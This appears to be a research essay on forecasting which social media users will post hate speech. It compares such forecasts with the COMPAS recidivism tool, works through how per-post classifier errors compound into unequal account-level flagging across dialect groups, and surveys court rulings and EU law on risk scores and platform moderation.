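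Scams were 29 percentage points more likely to disappear than neutral tweets, and adult content 17 points more likely. For hateful tweets the difference was 0.2 to 2.8 points, depending on which other factors the analysis adjusted for. Hate had no detectable effect on suspension. A model trained to predict suspensions on these data would therefore learn mainly to recognise scams and adult content, and it would classify more than nine in ten users who posted hateful tweets as innocent. The suspension labels in Ribeiro and colleagues' second Twitter task had the same weakness.

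Because so little of the record depends on hate, other factors, including who complains, can influence it more. In the neighbourhood study, users disproportionately reported descriptions of racism. Cheng and colleagues forecast bans more accurately when they included other users' votes, replies and complaints. A model that uses this information would learn from the prejudices of the people who report posts as well as from the behaviour of the people who write them. *X under Musk's leadership* notes that people who use minority dialects often say that platforms censor them disproportionately, though such complaints cannot show how large the difference is.

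Uneven coverage of languages is a second source of error. Tonneau and colleagues simulated a system in which a classifier ranks tweets and moderators review the highest-ranked ones, using the number of moderators the company reported for each language. Review noticeably reduced the hate people saw in English, French and German, but had almost no effect in Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese. About 1,000 moderators were enough to greatly reduce hate in German, while Arabic needed at least ten times as many because there was more to review and the classifiers were worse.

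Actual removal rates did not differ detectably between languages, perhaps because Twitter removed so little hate in any of them. If a platform enforced its rules more seriously in some languages, forecasts based on its records would be biased. If 5% of users in each of two language communities post hate, and moderators catch 60% of them in one community and 10% in the other, the records would show rates of 3% and 0.5%. A model trained on those records would rate users in the poorly moderated community as one-sixth as likely to post hate, and a platform that sent its moderators where the scores were high would keep neglecting that community.

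Sabadin and colleagues give two cases in which neglect of this kind had grave consequences. An assessment that Facebook commissioned found that the company had not done enough before 2018 to stop people using the platform to incite violence in Myanmar. Amnesty International reported that during the war in northern Ethiopia, Meta's algorithms amplified content targeting Tigrayans and its systems failed to deal with it properly. Excessive removal of posts can also harm the same communities. The paper on AfriHate, a collection of posts in fifteen African languages, describes both a lack of moderation and censorship by keyword in the Global South.

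Having a model decide which tweets are hateful would not correct the records. Tonneau and colleagues found that no classifier they tested, including the language model GPT-5.1, could catch most hateful tweets without also flagging many others. Many of these false alarms were crude or aggressive tweets that attacked no protected group. Sap and colleagues found that annotators were especially likely to put tweets in African American English in that category.

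### A twofold gap per post, a fourfold gap per person

Platforms and researchers usually judge an account by adding up its posts. Suppose that a classifier wrongly flags 1% of innocent posts by members of group A and 2% of innocent posts by members of group B. The platform marks an account as hateful after three flags in 100 posts. If each post has the same independent chance of a flag, the number of flags on an account follows the binomial distribution:

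chance of exactly k flags in n posts = (n choose k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

where p is the false positive rate per post and "n choose k" is the number of ways to pick k posts out of n. For people who have never posted anything hateful, this gives:

| | Group A (1% per post) | Group B (2% per post) |
|---|---|---|
| No flags | 36.6% | 13.3% |
| One flag | 37.0% | 27.1% |
| Two flags | 18.5% | 27.3% |
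| Three or more: marked as hateful | 7.9% | 32.3% |

A member of group B is twice as likely as a member of group A to have any one post wrongly flagged, but four times as likely to have their account marked. An auditor of the classifier would find that it handled 99% of innocent posts correctly for group A and 98% for group B, and might well conclude that the difference was trivial.

How far the gap grows depends on the rule:

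| Rule | Group A marked | Group B marked | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three flags in 20 posts | 0.1% | 0.7% | 7.0 |
| Three flags in 100 posts | 7.9% | 32.3% | 4.1 |
| Three flags in 500 posts | 87.7% | 99.7% | 1.1 |
| Five flags in 100 posts | 0.3% | 5.1% | 14.8 |

When flags are rare, the chance of collecting k flags is roughly proportional to p^k, where p is the error rate. Doubling the error rate multiplies that chance by up to 2^k, which is 8 for three flags and 32 for five. Requiring five flags instead of three protects most innocent people in both groups and shrinks the gap between the groups from 24 percentage points to 5. But if the groups are the same size, group B's share of the wrongly marked accounts rises from 80% to 94%. A count with no time limit eventually marks nearly everyone who posts often enough.

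The calculation assumes that errors fall evenly on everyone in a group, and they probably do not. Suppose instead that the classifier flags 40% of the posts of people who use a certain reclaimed word, and never flags anyone else. If 2.5% of group A and 5% of group B use the word, the average rates per post are still 1% and 2%. The platform would then mark everyone who uses the word, so the rate of marked users in group B would still be twice that in group A. The effect of dialect probably lies between these two cases, since some people use it in nearly every post and others only occasionally.

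Davidson and colleagues' classifier flagged 4.9% of tweets in Black-aligned language and 1.9% of those in white-aligned language as hate. If a platform had used it to mark every user with at least three flags in 100 tweets, and errors had been independent, it would have marked roughly 87% of users with Black-aligned language and 30% of those with white-aligned language. Some of those flags would have been correct. But only about 0.29% of tweets were hateful in the 2022 sample, so if the true rate was close to that for both groups, the great majority of flags would have been mistakes.

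Toxicity scores can be badly wrong for whole accounts. Sabadin and colleagues describe a 2021 study in which Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes ran the tweets of prominent American drag queens through a widely used toxicity scorer. A significant number of the drag queens' accounts were scored as more toxic than those of white nationalists. Drag queens often trade mock insults, which help the community cope with hostility, and the scorer rated them as if they were sincere. White nationalists can get lower scores by expressing their views politely.

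### Suspicion by association

Many account-level models also use a person's contacts. *Author Profiling for Hate Speech Detection* explains that this relies on homophily, the tendency of people to associate with others like themselves. If members of a community often post hate, the model can rate a person connected to that community as more likely to post it too.

Users who follow extremist accounts are often more likely, on average, to post hate, but judging individuals on that basis can be very unfair. Suppose that 1% of a platform's users post hate, and that 60% of them follow certain extremist accounts, compared with 2% of everyone else. Of 10,000 users, 60 hateful users and 198 others follow those accounts. Following them is a strong signal, since it raises a person's estimated risk from 1% to 23%, but about three quarters of the followers are innocent. Many of those will be journalists,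 researchers who study extremism, or people from the targeted group who want to know what others are saying about them. If 30% of researchers in the field follow the accounts, their false positive rate is fifteen times that of innocent users in general.

Some models do not distinguish following from being followed. *Author Profiling* links two people if either follows the other. If a racist followed a Black journalist to harass her, the model would link her to him, although she had done nothing. The training data make this worse. All 1,939 tweets labelled racist came from five of the 1,875 authors, so what the model learns about racism and networks is largely the position of those five people in this network.

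Using network information can also spread errors made about one user's posts to that user's contacts. In the example of groups A and B, the platform has wrongly marked 7.9% and 32.3% of innocent accounts. If everyone had 20 contacts, all innocent and all from their own group, a second model that treated anyone with five or more marked contacts as suspicious would flag about 2% of group A and 83% of group B. Real contacts are more mixed, and a real model would weigh them against other evidence, so the effect would be smaller. But a member of group B who wrote every post in standard English, and had never received a flag, could still get a high score because friends who wrote in dialect had been wrongly marked.

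The one direct test of this question had the opposite result. *Tackling Racial Bias in Automated Online Hate Detection* (Ahmed and Vidgen, 2021) compared models that identify hateful users with and without information about the users' social networks. The model that learned directly from the network was the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.908, and its best version wrongly flagged none of the African-American users who were not hateful.

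This is plausible if the labels on the network are accurate. When a person's wording looks suspicious only because of dialect, having no hateful contacts is evidence in their favour, and a model without the network cannot use it. The result is encouraging about dialect, but it doesn't show how the model treats journalists or targets of abuse, who look suspicious because of their contacts. A rate of zero is also less reliable if few people were tested. With 100 innocent users in the subset, a model with an actual false positive rate as high as 3% would still produce no false positives about one time in twenty.

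There are almost no audits like this, which report error rates by group for accounts instead of posts. The forecasts of who would be banned from CNN's comment section and who would join r/incels were published with overall accuracy figures but no breakdown by race or dialect. Platforms do not usually know their users' race, and researchers who infer it from dialect will miss Black users who write in standard English. The studies of single posts give good reason to expect unequal errors for accounts, but the size of those errors in any forecasting system now in use is unknown.

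## May a court or a platform act on a prediction?

Courts and legislators have mostly let officials use risk scores, but have limited how much a score may count and specified who must check it. The leading American case concerns COMPAS.

### Loomis: a score as one factor among several

Wisconsin prosecutors said Eric Loomis was the driver in a drive-by shooting and charged him with five offences. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The sentencing report included high COMPAS scores for pretrial, general and violent reoffending, with a warning that the scores were not meant to determine whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. The judge nevertheless cited the scores, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record on supervision in ruling out probation. The two sentences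 totalled six years in prison and five under supervision.

Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing, arguing that the use of the scores violated his right to due process. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin rejected all three of his arguments in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016).

He first argued that defendants have a right to be sentenced on accurate information, and that he could not check a score whose weights Northpointe kept secret. The court answered that he could check the 21 questions and answers attached to the report, such as the entry recording 12 earlier arrests, and could argue that the scores were wrong. Checking the answers could reveal a false one, but a defendant who confirmed them all would still have no way to discover a mistake in the calculation, such as the swapped formulas in OxRec, the Dutch probation tool.

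He also argued that a score based on group data denied him an individualised sentence. The court accepted that a sentence decided by the score alone might violate due process, but thought that a judge who weighed the score with other evidence would know more about the defendant.

The third argument was that COMPAS takes sex into account. The two sides disagreed about how it does so, because the formula was secret. The court held that using sex makes the scores more accurate, and that Loomis had not shown that the judge relied on it. The Broward County data support the point about accuracy, since women there reoffended less often than men with the same score. Loomis had not brought an equal protection claim, so the court did not decide whether accuracy would justify using sex under that clause.

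Judges in Wisconsin may consider a COMPAS score when deciding whether to divert low-risk offenders from prison, whether someone can be supervised safely in the community, and what conditions to set for that supervision. They may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and it may not be the deciding factor on community supervision. They must also give reasons for the sentence that are independent of the score.

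It is hard to see how a judge could follow all of these rules at once. Suppose two defendants are heading for prison for the same crime. The judge diverts the one with a low score to a treatment programme and imprisons the one with a high score. The rules permit using the score for diversion, but the score is also the reason only one of them is in prison.

The court required any presentence report with a COMPAS score to list these limits, and to warn the judge that:

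- Northpointe has treated the tool as a trade secret and does not disclose how it weighs the factors.
- The scores can identify groups of high-risk offenders, but not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised questions about whether the scores disproportionately rate minority offenders as higher risk.
- The tool compares defendants with a national sample, nobody had yet validated it for Wisconsin, and such tools need constant monitoring and updating.
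- Northpointe developed COMPAS for corrections departments' decisions on treatment, supervision and parole, and not for sentencing.

The warning about minority offenders gives a judge little to act on. In Broward County, Black and white defendants with the same score were rearrested at similar rates, so the rearrest data do not support mentally lowering a Black defendant's score because of the warning. Bias in arrests might justify it, however.

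Two justices agreed with the result but wrote separately. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack wrote that judges may consider COMPAS but may not rely on it. Justice Shirley Abrahamson would have required judges to discuss the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record. She also complained that neither side could explain at the hearing how COMPAS works, and that her colleagues had refused a brief from Northpointe although the court "needed all the help it could get".

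The sentencing judge had said afterwards that the sentence would have been the same without the score, and the court accepted this. Accepting such statements makes the limits hard to enforce, because a judge can nearly always point to the crime or the defendant's record, and an appeal court cannot find out what the sentence would otherwise have been.

### Ewert: who has to show that a tool works?

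Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis prisoner in Canada, challenged five tools that the federal prison service used to assess the risk of reoffending and violence. He argued that nobody had shown the tools to be accurate for Indigenous people. The results could affect a prisoner's security classification, parole hearings and eligibility for escorted leave, according to Matychuk's *Eighteen Years of Inmate Litigation Culminates with Some Success*.

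Ewert won his case, *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), by seven votes to two in the Supreme Court of Canada. A statute requires the prison service to take all reasonable steps to ensure that the information it uses about offenders is accurate, and the majority held that a risk score counts as information. It ruled that the service had broken the law by continuing to use the risk-assessment tools without checking them, despite long-standing concerns. It did not find that the tools were biased, and it rejected Ewert's constitutional claims. In practice, the service had to review the tools or stop using them, as meadowlakeNOW's *Prison psychological tests must be fair to Indigenous inmates* (2018) reported.

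Wisconsin had not validated COMPAS on its own population either. This led to a warning in the presentence report, while in Canada a similar omission made it unlawful to use the tools. The outcomes differed largely because Loomis relied on the constitution and Ewert won on a statute. An American state could impose the Canadian duty by passing a law.

### What the European ban covers

Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(d) of the European Union's AI Act has banned selling, putting into service or using an AI system to predict whether a person will commit a crime, if the prediction is based solely on profiling or on the person's traits and characteristics. Profiling means the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone, for instance their behaviour or reliability. Fines for breaking Article 5 can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*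 (Pingen, 2025).

A great deal depends on the word "solely". The ban does not apply to a system that supports a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to the crime. Other facts may also take a system outside the ban, provided that they are real, substantial and meaningful. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, which are not binding, give examples:

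| Use | Commission's view |
|---|---|
| Police predict terrorism from age, nationality, address, type of car and marital status | Banned |
| Police score children partly on the risk levels of their siblings and friends | Probably banned |
| A judge deciding on pretrial detention consults a tool trained on criminal history, age group, social behaviour, income and employment | Not banned |
| Officials considering early release use a profile to support their own assessment of past offences and progress | Not banned |
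| Software predicts where burglaries will happen | Not banned, unless the area's score feeds into a person's profile |
| An authority predicts who will commit minor traffic offences | Not banned, because these are administrative offences |

A European court would probably be within the law if it used COMPAS as the judge does in the third example, where the tool's inputs are much the same. The Commission places such a tool outside the ban because a judge makes the assessment from facts about the case, so the exemption is justified only to the extent that the judge decides independently of the score. A footnote in the guidelines cites OxRec as an example of a system that offers opportunities for law enforcement. The guidelines appeared a year before the Dutch inspectorate reported OxRec's faults.

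The AI Act also does not cover systems used exclusively for national security. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* points out that the guidelines do not explain where national security ends and law enforcement begins.

### Duties that have not started, and a dispute over who has them

Tools that the ban does not cover still count as "high-risk" if police or other law enforcement authorities, or someone acting for them, use them to assess the risk of offending or reoffending. For these tools, the AI Act requires risk management, checks on the data, transparency, accuracy, and oversight by people with the training and authority to disregard the output.

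These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect six days earlier postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems of this kind, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the amendment only delayed the problem, because the demands on high-risk systems are excessive and postponing them does not fix that. For someone a probation officer is assessing now, the delay also means another sixteen months without the safeguards.

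Dutch lawyers and officials disagree about which tools these duties will cover. The inspectorate decided that OxRec is an AI system, because a statistical method called Cox regression derived its weights from the records of Swedish prisoners. It decided that three other tools, which probation staff use for men convicted of sexual offences, are not, because people devised their rules.

Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues (2026), in *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening?* ("What falls under the AI Act?"), think that the inspectorate was too sure of both answers. The Act defines an AI system partly by its ability to infer from input how to produce output such as predictions. It doesn't matter that OxRec stopped learning once it was in use, since adapting is optional under the definition. The harder question is what counts as inference. In a Cox regression, people choose the variables and how to combine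 them, and the computer estimates only the weights. A neural network also finds combinations that nobody specified, for example that young defendants with many convictions form a separate risk group. A court could therefore decide that OxRec infers too little to be an AI system under the Act.

However, many computer scientists class equally simple methods, including some spam filters, as machine learning. The Commission's separate guidelines on the definition exempt very simple predictions, such as using last week's average temperature as tomorrow's forecast, but OxRec combines many factors and no rule of thumb would reproduce it. The other three tools also rest on statistical research, and Bijlsma and colleagues do not accept the inspectorate's reason for leaving them out. They think the exemption for human-made rules is meant for tasks like sorting a database.

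They do not choose between the readings. A broad reading would make the Act a regulation of statistics, which would affect schools, banks and hospitals, while a narrow one would leave out scores that can affect a person's freedom, in a field that the Act classifies as high-risk. The EU Court of Justice will have to settle the question.

The inspectorate's distinction would also encourage a poor way of building tools. COMPAS would be an AI system because its weights come from data, but a points scale with weights agreed by a committee would not be, even if it predicted worse and its inputs were just as biased. A tool outside the definition would be exempt from both the ban and the high-risk duties.

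### Decisions made by software alone

Data-protection law applies whether or not a tool counts as AI. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. A separate directive for police and criminal justice allows solely automated decisions of this kind only if a law authorises them and provides safeguards, which must include the right to have a human intervene.

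Having a human sign the decision may not be enough. In 2022 the EU Court of Justice considered software that checks airline passengers for links to serious crime, and required a person to review each match individually, using objective criteria. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the court held that a score can itself be an automated decision when another company draws strongly on it to decide whether to offer a contract. By that reasoning, a company that sold risk scores for users could be making automated decisions itself if platforms nearly always followed them. The reasoning is less certain to cover a probation score, because a different law governs criminal justice data.

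Zuiderveen Borgesius (2020) notes in *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* that many of the risks of discrimination are the same whether a computer decides alone or a person decides with its help. People may follow a computer's advice because it seems rational or because doing so reduces their own responsibility. European discrimination law covers both situations and can prohibit a neutral rule that disproportionately harms an ethnic group, unless there is an objective justification. But victims have to show the disproportionate effect, and someone who sees only their own result cannot tell how the system treated others.

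### What platforms owe the users they restrict

The EU's Digital Services Act requires a platform to give users a statement of reasons when it removes their posts or suspends their accounts because their content is illegal or breaks its rules. The statement must include the facts, the law or contract term the platform relied on, and whether it used automated tools. The user then has at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge, and the platform may not decide the complaint by software alone. The user can also take the dispute to court or to a certified outside body, whose decision is not binding. Small companies are exempt from the complaint and outside settlement rules.

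Platforms must also suspend users who frequently post manifestly illegal content, after a warning and for a reasonable period. They must consider how many such items the user posted in a given period, what share of the user's posts these made up, how serious they were and, where possible, what the user intended. Considering the share protects people who post a lot.

All of these rules concern content that the user has already posted. A platform that suspended somebody purely because of a forecast would have no post to cite. The duty to give reasons might not apply, because the Act attaches it to restrictions based on the user's content. In that case, the user would have to rely on data-protection or contract law to get an explanation.

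American platforms have far more freedom. Constitutional due process, which Loomis invoked, restricts governments, not private companies. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects platforms from most lawsuits over moderation, and no general federal law requires them to give reasons or hear appeals. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a majority of the US Supreme Court treated a platform's choices about which posts to show in its feeds as protected expression, though the Court sent the cases back to lower courts. A platform could probably suspend an American user on a prediction alone, unless that broke its contract with the user or a discrimination law.

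### Could the crime-prediction ban cover a forecast of hate speech?

No court or regulator appears to have ruled on this, so the answer has to come from the wording of the AI Act and the guidelines. It depends largely on whether the model predicts a crime. Some hate speech, such as public incitement to violence or hatred against a racial or religious group, is a crime in EU countries. Platforms also prohibit a lot of legal speech, so predicting that someone will break a platform's rules is not the same as predicting a crime.

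Even a forecast of criminal posts would usually fall outside the ban if a platform made it for its own purposes. According to the Commission, the ban can apply to a private company in three situations: when the law gives it public powers, when it acts for the police, or when it has a legal obligation to assess the risk that people will commit specific crimes. Banks have such an obligation for money laundering. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to tell the authorities if they become aware of information suggesting that a crime threatening someone's life or safety is likely, but it does not require them to score their users.

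If police ask a platform for a list of users likely to commit hate crimes, however, the ban could apply to both the police and the platform. A model that relied on a user's contacts and on other people's comments, as several of the published models do, would closely resemble the banned example of scoring children by their friends. If the user had already posted illegal threats and an officer was investigating those threats, the system would probably be lawful, because the investigation would rest on verifiable facts.

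The AI Act's separate ban on social scoring may be a greater legal risk for platforms acting on their own behalf. It covers private companies and can apply even when a human takes part in the decision. The Commission says that platforms may profile users for safety if they use relevant data and any harm to the user is not disproportionate to the gravity of the user's misbehaviour. If a model flags a user before any offence, there may be no misbehaviour to weigh the harm against. Sending that user's next post to a moderator might still be proportionate, but closing the account would be very hard to justify.

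## Which lessons of COMPAS hold for predicting online hate?

COMPAS and tools that forecast online hate both turn records of a person's past behaviour into a score for their future behaviour. The settings differ in how common the outcome is, who records it, what auditors know about the people scored and what happens to those who score high.

| Lesson from COMPAS | For online hate | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
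| Different base rates force unequal error rates | Holds | The identity works at any base rate |
| About half or more of flagged people go on to do it | Fails | Hate is far rarer than rearrest |
| Records of the behaviour can be biased | Holds | One company writes the rule, records the breach and sets the penalty |
| Nobody sees what jailed people would have done | Holds in changed form | Platforms see most public posts until they suspend someone |
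| A tool needs testing on the people it will score | Holds in changed form | Language changes, so a test goes out of date sooner |
| People predict no better than a simple formula | Fails, for lack of evidence | Nobody appears to have compared the two |
| A false positive can cost someone their freedom | Holds in changed form | Platforms have milder responses |
| Auditors should compare errors by group | Holds in changed form | Platforms rarely know users' race or religion |

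### The identity when hate is rare

In the corrected Broward data, 43% of Black and 30% of white defendants reoffended. By contrast, Tonneau and colleagues found that 0.29% of tweets were hateful. *HateDay* (2024), an earlier paper from the same project, found an average of 0.7%, and less than 2% in every language and country. *HateDay* also counted attacks on political groups, which probably explains much of why its figure is higher.

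The share of users who ever post abuse is higher than the share of posts that are abusive. According to *Understanding Longitudinal Behaviors of Toxic Accounts on Reddit* (2022), 3.1% of the accounts that commented on Reddit posted at least one toxic comment. Toxic comments include insults that don't target a protected group, so the share of accounts that post hate should be lower.

Suppose that 0.5% of group A and 1% of group B post hate in a given period. A model catches half of them in each group, and half of its flags are right, so the false negative rate and the positive predictive value are both 50%. Chouldechova's identity then gives:

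group A: 0.005/0.995 × 0.5/0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25%

group B: 0.01/0.99 × 0.5/0.5 × 0.5 = 0.51%

With 100,000 people in each group, the counts are:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Post hate | 500 | 1,000 |
| Flagged, and post hate | 250 | 500 |
| Flagged, but innocent | 250 | 500 |
| False positive rate | 0.25% | 0.51% |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 50% | 50% |

Innocent members of group B are twice as likely as innocent members of group A to be flagged, although the gap is only a quarter of a percentage point. In Broward County, the difference in corrected base rates alone would have made the false positive rate about 1.8 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones, so the ratio here is slightly larger. Half of the people flagged are innocent, and a real forecast would probably do much worse. Across all the users studied in the forecast of who would join r/incels, fewer than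 1% of flags would have been right.

### Which figure should an auditor watch?

A false positive rate of 0.5%, or a gap of a few points between groups, can look small and still mean many wrong flags. Suppose the model still catches half of group B's hateful users, but only 10% of its flags in that group are right. It then flags 5,000 members of group B, of whom 4,500 are innocent, and the group's false positive rate is 4.5%. An auditor who looked only at false positive rates and allowed a gap of five points would pass this model, although it wrongly flags 18 times as many people in group B as in group A.

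Checking the ratio would catch this, but the ratio can also be high when nothing is wrong with the model. In the table above, the ratio is two only because twice as many members of group B post hate.

The first figure to check is the share of each group's flags that are wrong. It is 50% for both groups in the table and 90% for group B under the worse model. It also takes little work to measure, because reviewers need to read only the flagged accounts. Measuring how much hate the model misses takes far more work. Only 250 of the 99,500 unflagged members of group A post hate, so reviewers would have to read about 40,000 accounts to find 100 who do. In Broward County, by contrast, researchers could use arrest records to identify the reoffenders whom COMPAS missed.

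The auditor should also report how many innocent people the model flags per 100,000 members of each group, because two groups can have the same share of wrong flags while one has twice as many innocent people flagged per 100,000. When hate is this rare, this rate is almost the same as the false positive rate. Both the share of wrong flags and the rate per 100,000 depend on reviewers who can tell dialect from abuse, because a reviewer who repeats the model's mistake will count a wrong flag as right.

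### One company writes the rule and keeps the records

In Broward County, legislators defined the crimes, police made the arrests, courts decided the cases and a private company supplied the scores. A platform can do all of this itself. It can also change how many offenders it has by changing its definition. Lee, Neumann and colleagues (2025), in *Americans overestimate how many social media users post harmful content*, reanalysed the Reddit data with different thresholds on an automatic score for severe toxicity:

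| Threshold on the toxicity score | Accounts with at least one severely toxic comment |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3.1% |
| 0.8 | 13.9% |
| 0.7 | 20.6% |
| 0.5 | 33.1% |

The base rate rises more than tenfold without any change in what people wrote. *The Content Moderator's Dilemma* (2024) similarly concludes that a significant fraction of Twitter users post some toxic content, so moderating by toxicity score would affect more than a fringe of users.

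*HatePRISM* (2025), a survey of platforms' policies, found no strict definition of hate speech in the rules of Telegram, WhatsApp, TikTok or Gab. Some platforms, including WhatsApp and TikTok, offered no label for hateful content when users reported a post. A model trained on those reports would have trouble telling reports of hate from other complaints.

However, a platform can correct its records by drawing a random sample of old posts and having people label them, whether or not a moderator ever acted on them. Tonneau and colleagues sampled and labelled posts this way from outside the company. Police cannot do the same, because they cannot go back and observe a burglary that no one reported. Label bias is therefore easier to repair online, provided that the platform pays for the work.

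The selective labels problem is also smaller, because a platform can see the public posts of both flagged and unflagged users. The problem returns when the platform suspends someone. If it suspends all 500 people flagged in group A, it will never learn that 250 of them would have posted no hate. A court has the same problem with defendants it jails, but a platform can send flagged users to review instead and keep observing them.

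A platform's information about a person can still be incomplete. *HatePRISM* found that nine platforms allow pseudonymous accounts, so a suspended user may come back under another name with a clean record. Outside researchers have even less information. The service that Tonneau and colleagues used to check old tweets showed that a tweet was gone, but not whether Twitter or the author had deleted it.

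### Why a test goes out of date

A user can avoid words that trigger a hate classifier, but a defendant cannot change their age or criminal record to get a lower COMPAS score. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent more than five million queries to five commercial moderation services. The services often relied on words for groups, such as "black", to predict hate, and all of them missed too much implicit hate, which uses coded language. One such statement in the test data tied people's worth to the melanin in their skin without using a slur or naming a race.

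People who want to spread hate have a reason to learn which words trigger a flag, while people chatting to friends in dialect usually do not know there is anything to avoid. If users respond this way, a model left unchanged will catch fewer committed haters over time but keep flagging the same innocent people.

COMPAS also needs regular testing, and the Dutch probation tool OxRec predicted less well in the Netherlands than in Sweden. But language changes faster than the link between age and rearrest, so a two-year-old test is a less reliable guide to the accuracy of a hate forecast than to that of COMPAS. Ollagnier adds that many forecasting methods are closely tied to the platform that supplied their data.

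### What would people do without the model?

Researchers could compare COMPAS with untrained people because they could check both sets of predictions against later arrests. Whether a post is hateful is itself a human judgement, so there is no such independent outcome to check predictions against.

People often disagree about whether a tweet is hateful. Tonneau and colleagues had three native speakers sort each tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral. Their agreement was 0.50 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, ranging from 0.36 for Spanish to 0.65 for Turkish. The researchers then scored the classifiers against the majority label, so any disagreement with the majority counted as a classifier error. The results are good evidence that the classifiers do not reproduce careful human labels, but they cannot show how often a single hurried moderator would make a mistake.

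A fair comparison of human and algorithmic forecasts would give moderators a user's first ten posts, as Cheng and colleagues gave their model, and ask them to predict whether that user will later post hate. Nobody appears to have done this. So the finding that a formula matches human judgement about reoffending is no reason to expect the same for hate.

### When both errors hurt the same people

In the dispute over COMPAS, Black defendants suffered more of the false positives, while the harm from false negatives fell on the victims of people who were released. These groups overlap, since many victims of crime are Black, but a burglary victim can belong to any group. Hate speech attacks people because of their group, and members of that group also use words and describe experiences that classifiers mistake for hate, so both kinds of error can harm the same group.

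Hartmann and colleagues found that the same services missed coded hate against LGBTQIA+ people especially often and flagged too much harmless content about LGBTQIA+, Black, Jewish and Muslim people. The services also flagged too many reclaimed slurs and replies to hate.

Suppose a platform has 1,000 posts that mention gay people, of which 100 are attacks. With a low threshold, it removes 70 attacks and 180 harmless posts. With a high one, it removes 40 attacks and 45 harmless posts. Raising the threshold would protect gay users from some censorship but expose them to more abuse, because it would restore 135 harmless posts, many of them probably by gay users, and leave up 30 more attacks.

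The usual way to narrow a racial gap in court predictions is to raise the threshold for the group with more false positives, but this works less well for online hate. A better classifier, or a person who can tell an insult from a joke between friends, would reduce both false positives and false negatives for that group. The people affected may disagree about which error is worse, so a platform should ask them before it chooses a threshold.

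### Matching the response to the cost of an error

A false positive matters less if the response is mild, and platforms have more mild options than judges do.

| Response | What an innocent user loses | Can the platform undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt before posting | A few seconds | There is little to undo |
| Slower reach | Part of the audience, perhaps without knowing | Partly, since an old post rarely regains attention |
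| Human review | Some privacy, and time if the post has to wait | Partly |
| Suspension | Contacts, an audience and sometimes income | Partly, after an appeal |

In Corbett-Davies and Goel's model, detaining someone is worthwhile if their risk of committing a crime is greater than the cost of detention divided by the benefit of preventing a crime. The same rule applies to responding to a flag. If half of the flags are right, the response has to do more than twice as much good per hateful user flagged as it does harm per person flagged. If 0.7% are right, it has to do about 144 times as much good, which only a very mild response is likely to achieve.

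There is good evidence that prompts reduce offensive replies. *Reconsidering Tweets* (Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, 2021) describes a six-week trial with 219,052 Twitter users. When an algorithm classified a reply as offensive, users in the treatment group saw a message asking whether they wanted to review it before posting. They sent the reply unchanged 69% of the time, revised it 22% of the time and cancelled it 9% of the time. They sent an average of 5.80 offensive replies each, 6.4% fewer than the control group's 6.20. Their total number of replies did not change significantly.

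The researchers counted offensive replies with the same algorithm that triggered the prompt. A user who misspelled a slur to get past it would therefore count as a success, so the true reduction may be smaller than measured. Users were also more likely to ignore the prompt the more often they saw it. *Investigating the heterogenous effects of a massive content moderation intervention via Difference-in-Differences* (2024) notes that a small fraction of users in a Twitter test of such warnings became more toxic.

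*Post Guidance for Online Communities* (Horta Ribeiro, West and colleagues, 2024) tested a related idea on 97,616 Reddit users. As people drafted a post, the software checked it against rules written by the community's moderators. Users with the feature had 34.9% fewer posts removed automatically and 9.4% fewer reported, and 5.8% more of their posts were still up after 72 hours. Many of the rules concerned matters such as ending a title with a question mark, so the trial is better evidence about careless mistakes than about hate.

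Neither of these measures needs a forecast about the user, because the software reacts to the draft. A trial in Nigeria, by contrast, selected people by their past behaviour. Jahani, Kolic and colleagues (2026), in *Celebrity messages reduce online hate and limit its spread*, studied 73,136 users of X who had posted, shared or liked at least two posts that a model classed as ethnic hate. They randomly chose about half of these users to receive short videos in which Nigerian celebrities encouraged better behaviour.

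Hate posts fell by 2.5% in the chosen group, or by an estimated 5.5% among the users who received a video. About 75% of the reduction lasted for the next four months. A user wrongly included in this campaign would have lost almost nothing. But the videos had no significant effect on the more hateful half of the users. Total posting also fell by 4.6%, so the campaign may have made people post less of everything, not just less hate.

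The evidence on reducing the reach of hateful posts is more mixed. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) describes a large experiment that removed personalised ranking from some users' feeds. Sharing of toxic posts barely changed overall. It fell among users who had been seeing the most toxic content, and did not rise among those who had been seeing the least, although they now saw more. Reducing the reach of hateful posts would therefore probably spare many people from reading them, but change the behaviour of only a few. Users would also find reduced reach harder to notice and challenge than a suspension.

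Human review is affordable for posts. The classifiers that Tonneau and colleagues tested ranked about half of hateful tweets in the top 3.2%, so moderators would not have to read everything. The researchers assumed three people would check each English tweet, each reviewing 100 tweets an hour at $20 an hour, which comes to 60 cents a tweet. They estimated that preventing 80% of exposure to hate in English would cost about 1.3% of Twitter's annual revenue. With the number of moderators Twitter reported, review would have prevented only 24.5% of exposure on average across six languages.

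Reviewing people is much more expensive. At the same rate, three people reading 200 posts from one account would cost $120, so checking the roughly 25,000 accounts flagged in the incel forecast would cost about $3 million and find 173 future members. A forecast is more useful for deciding which new posts moderators should read first.

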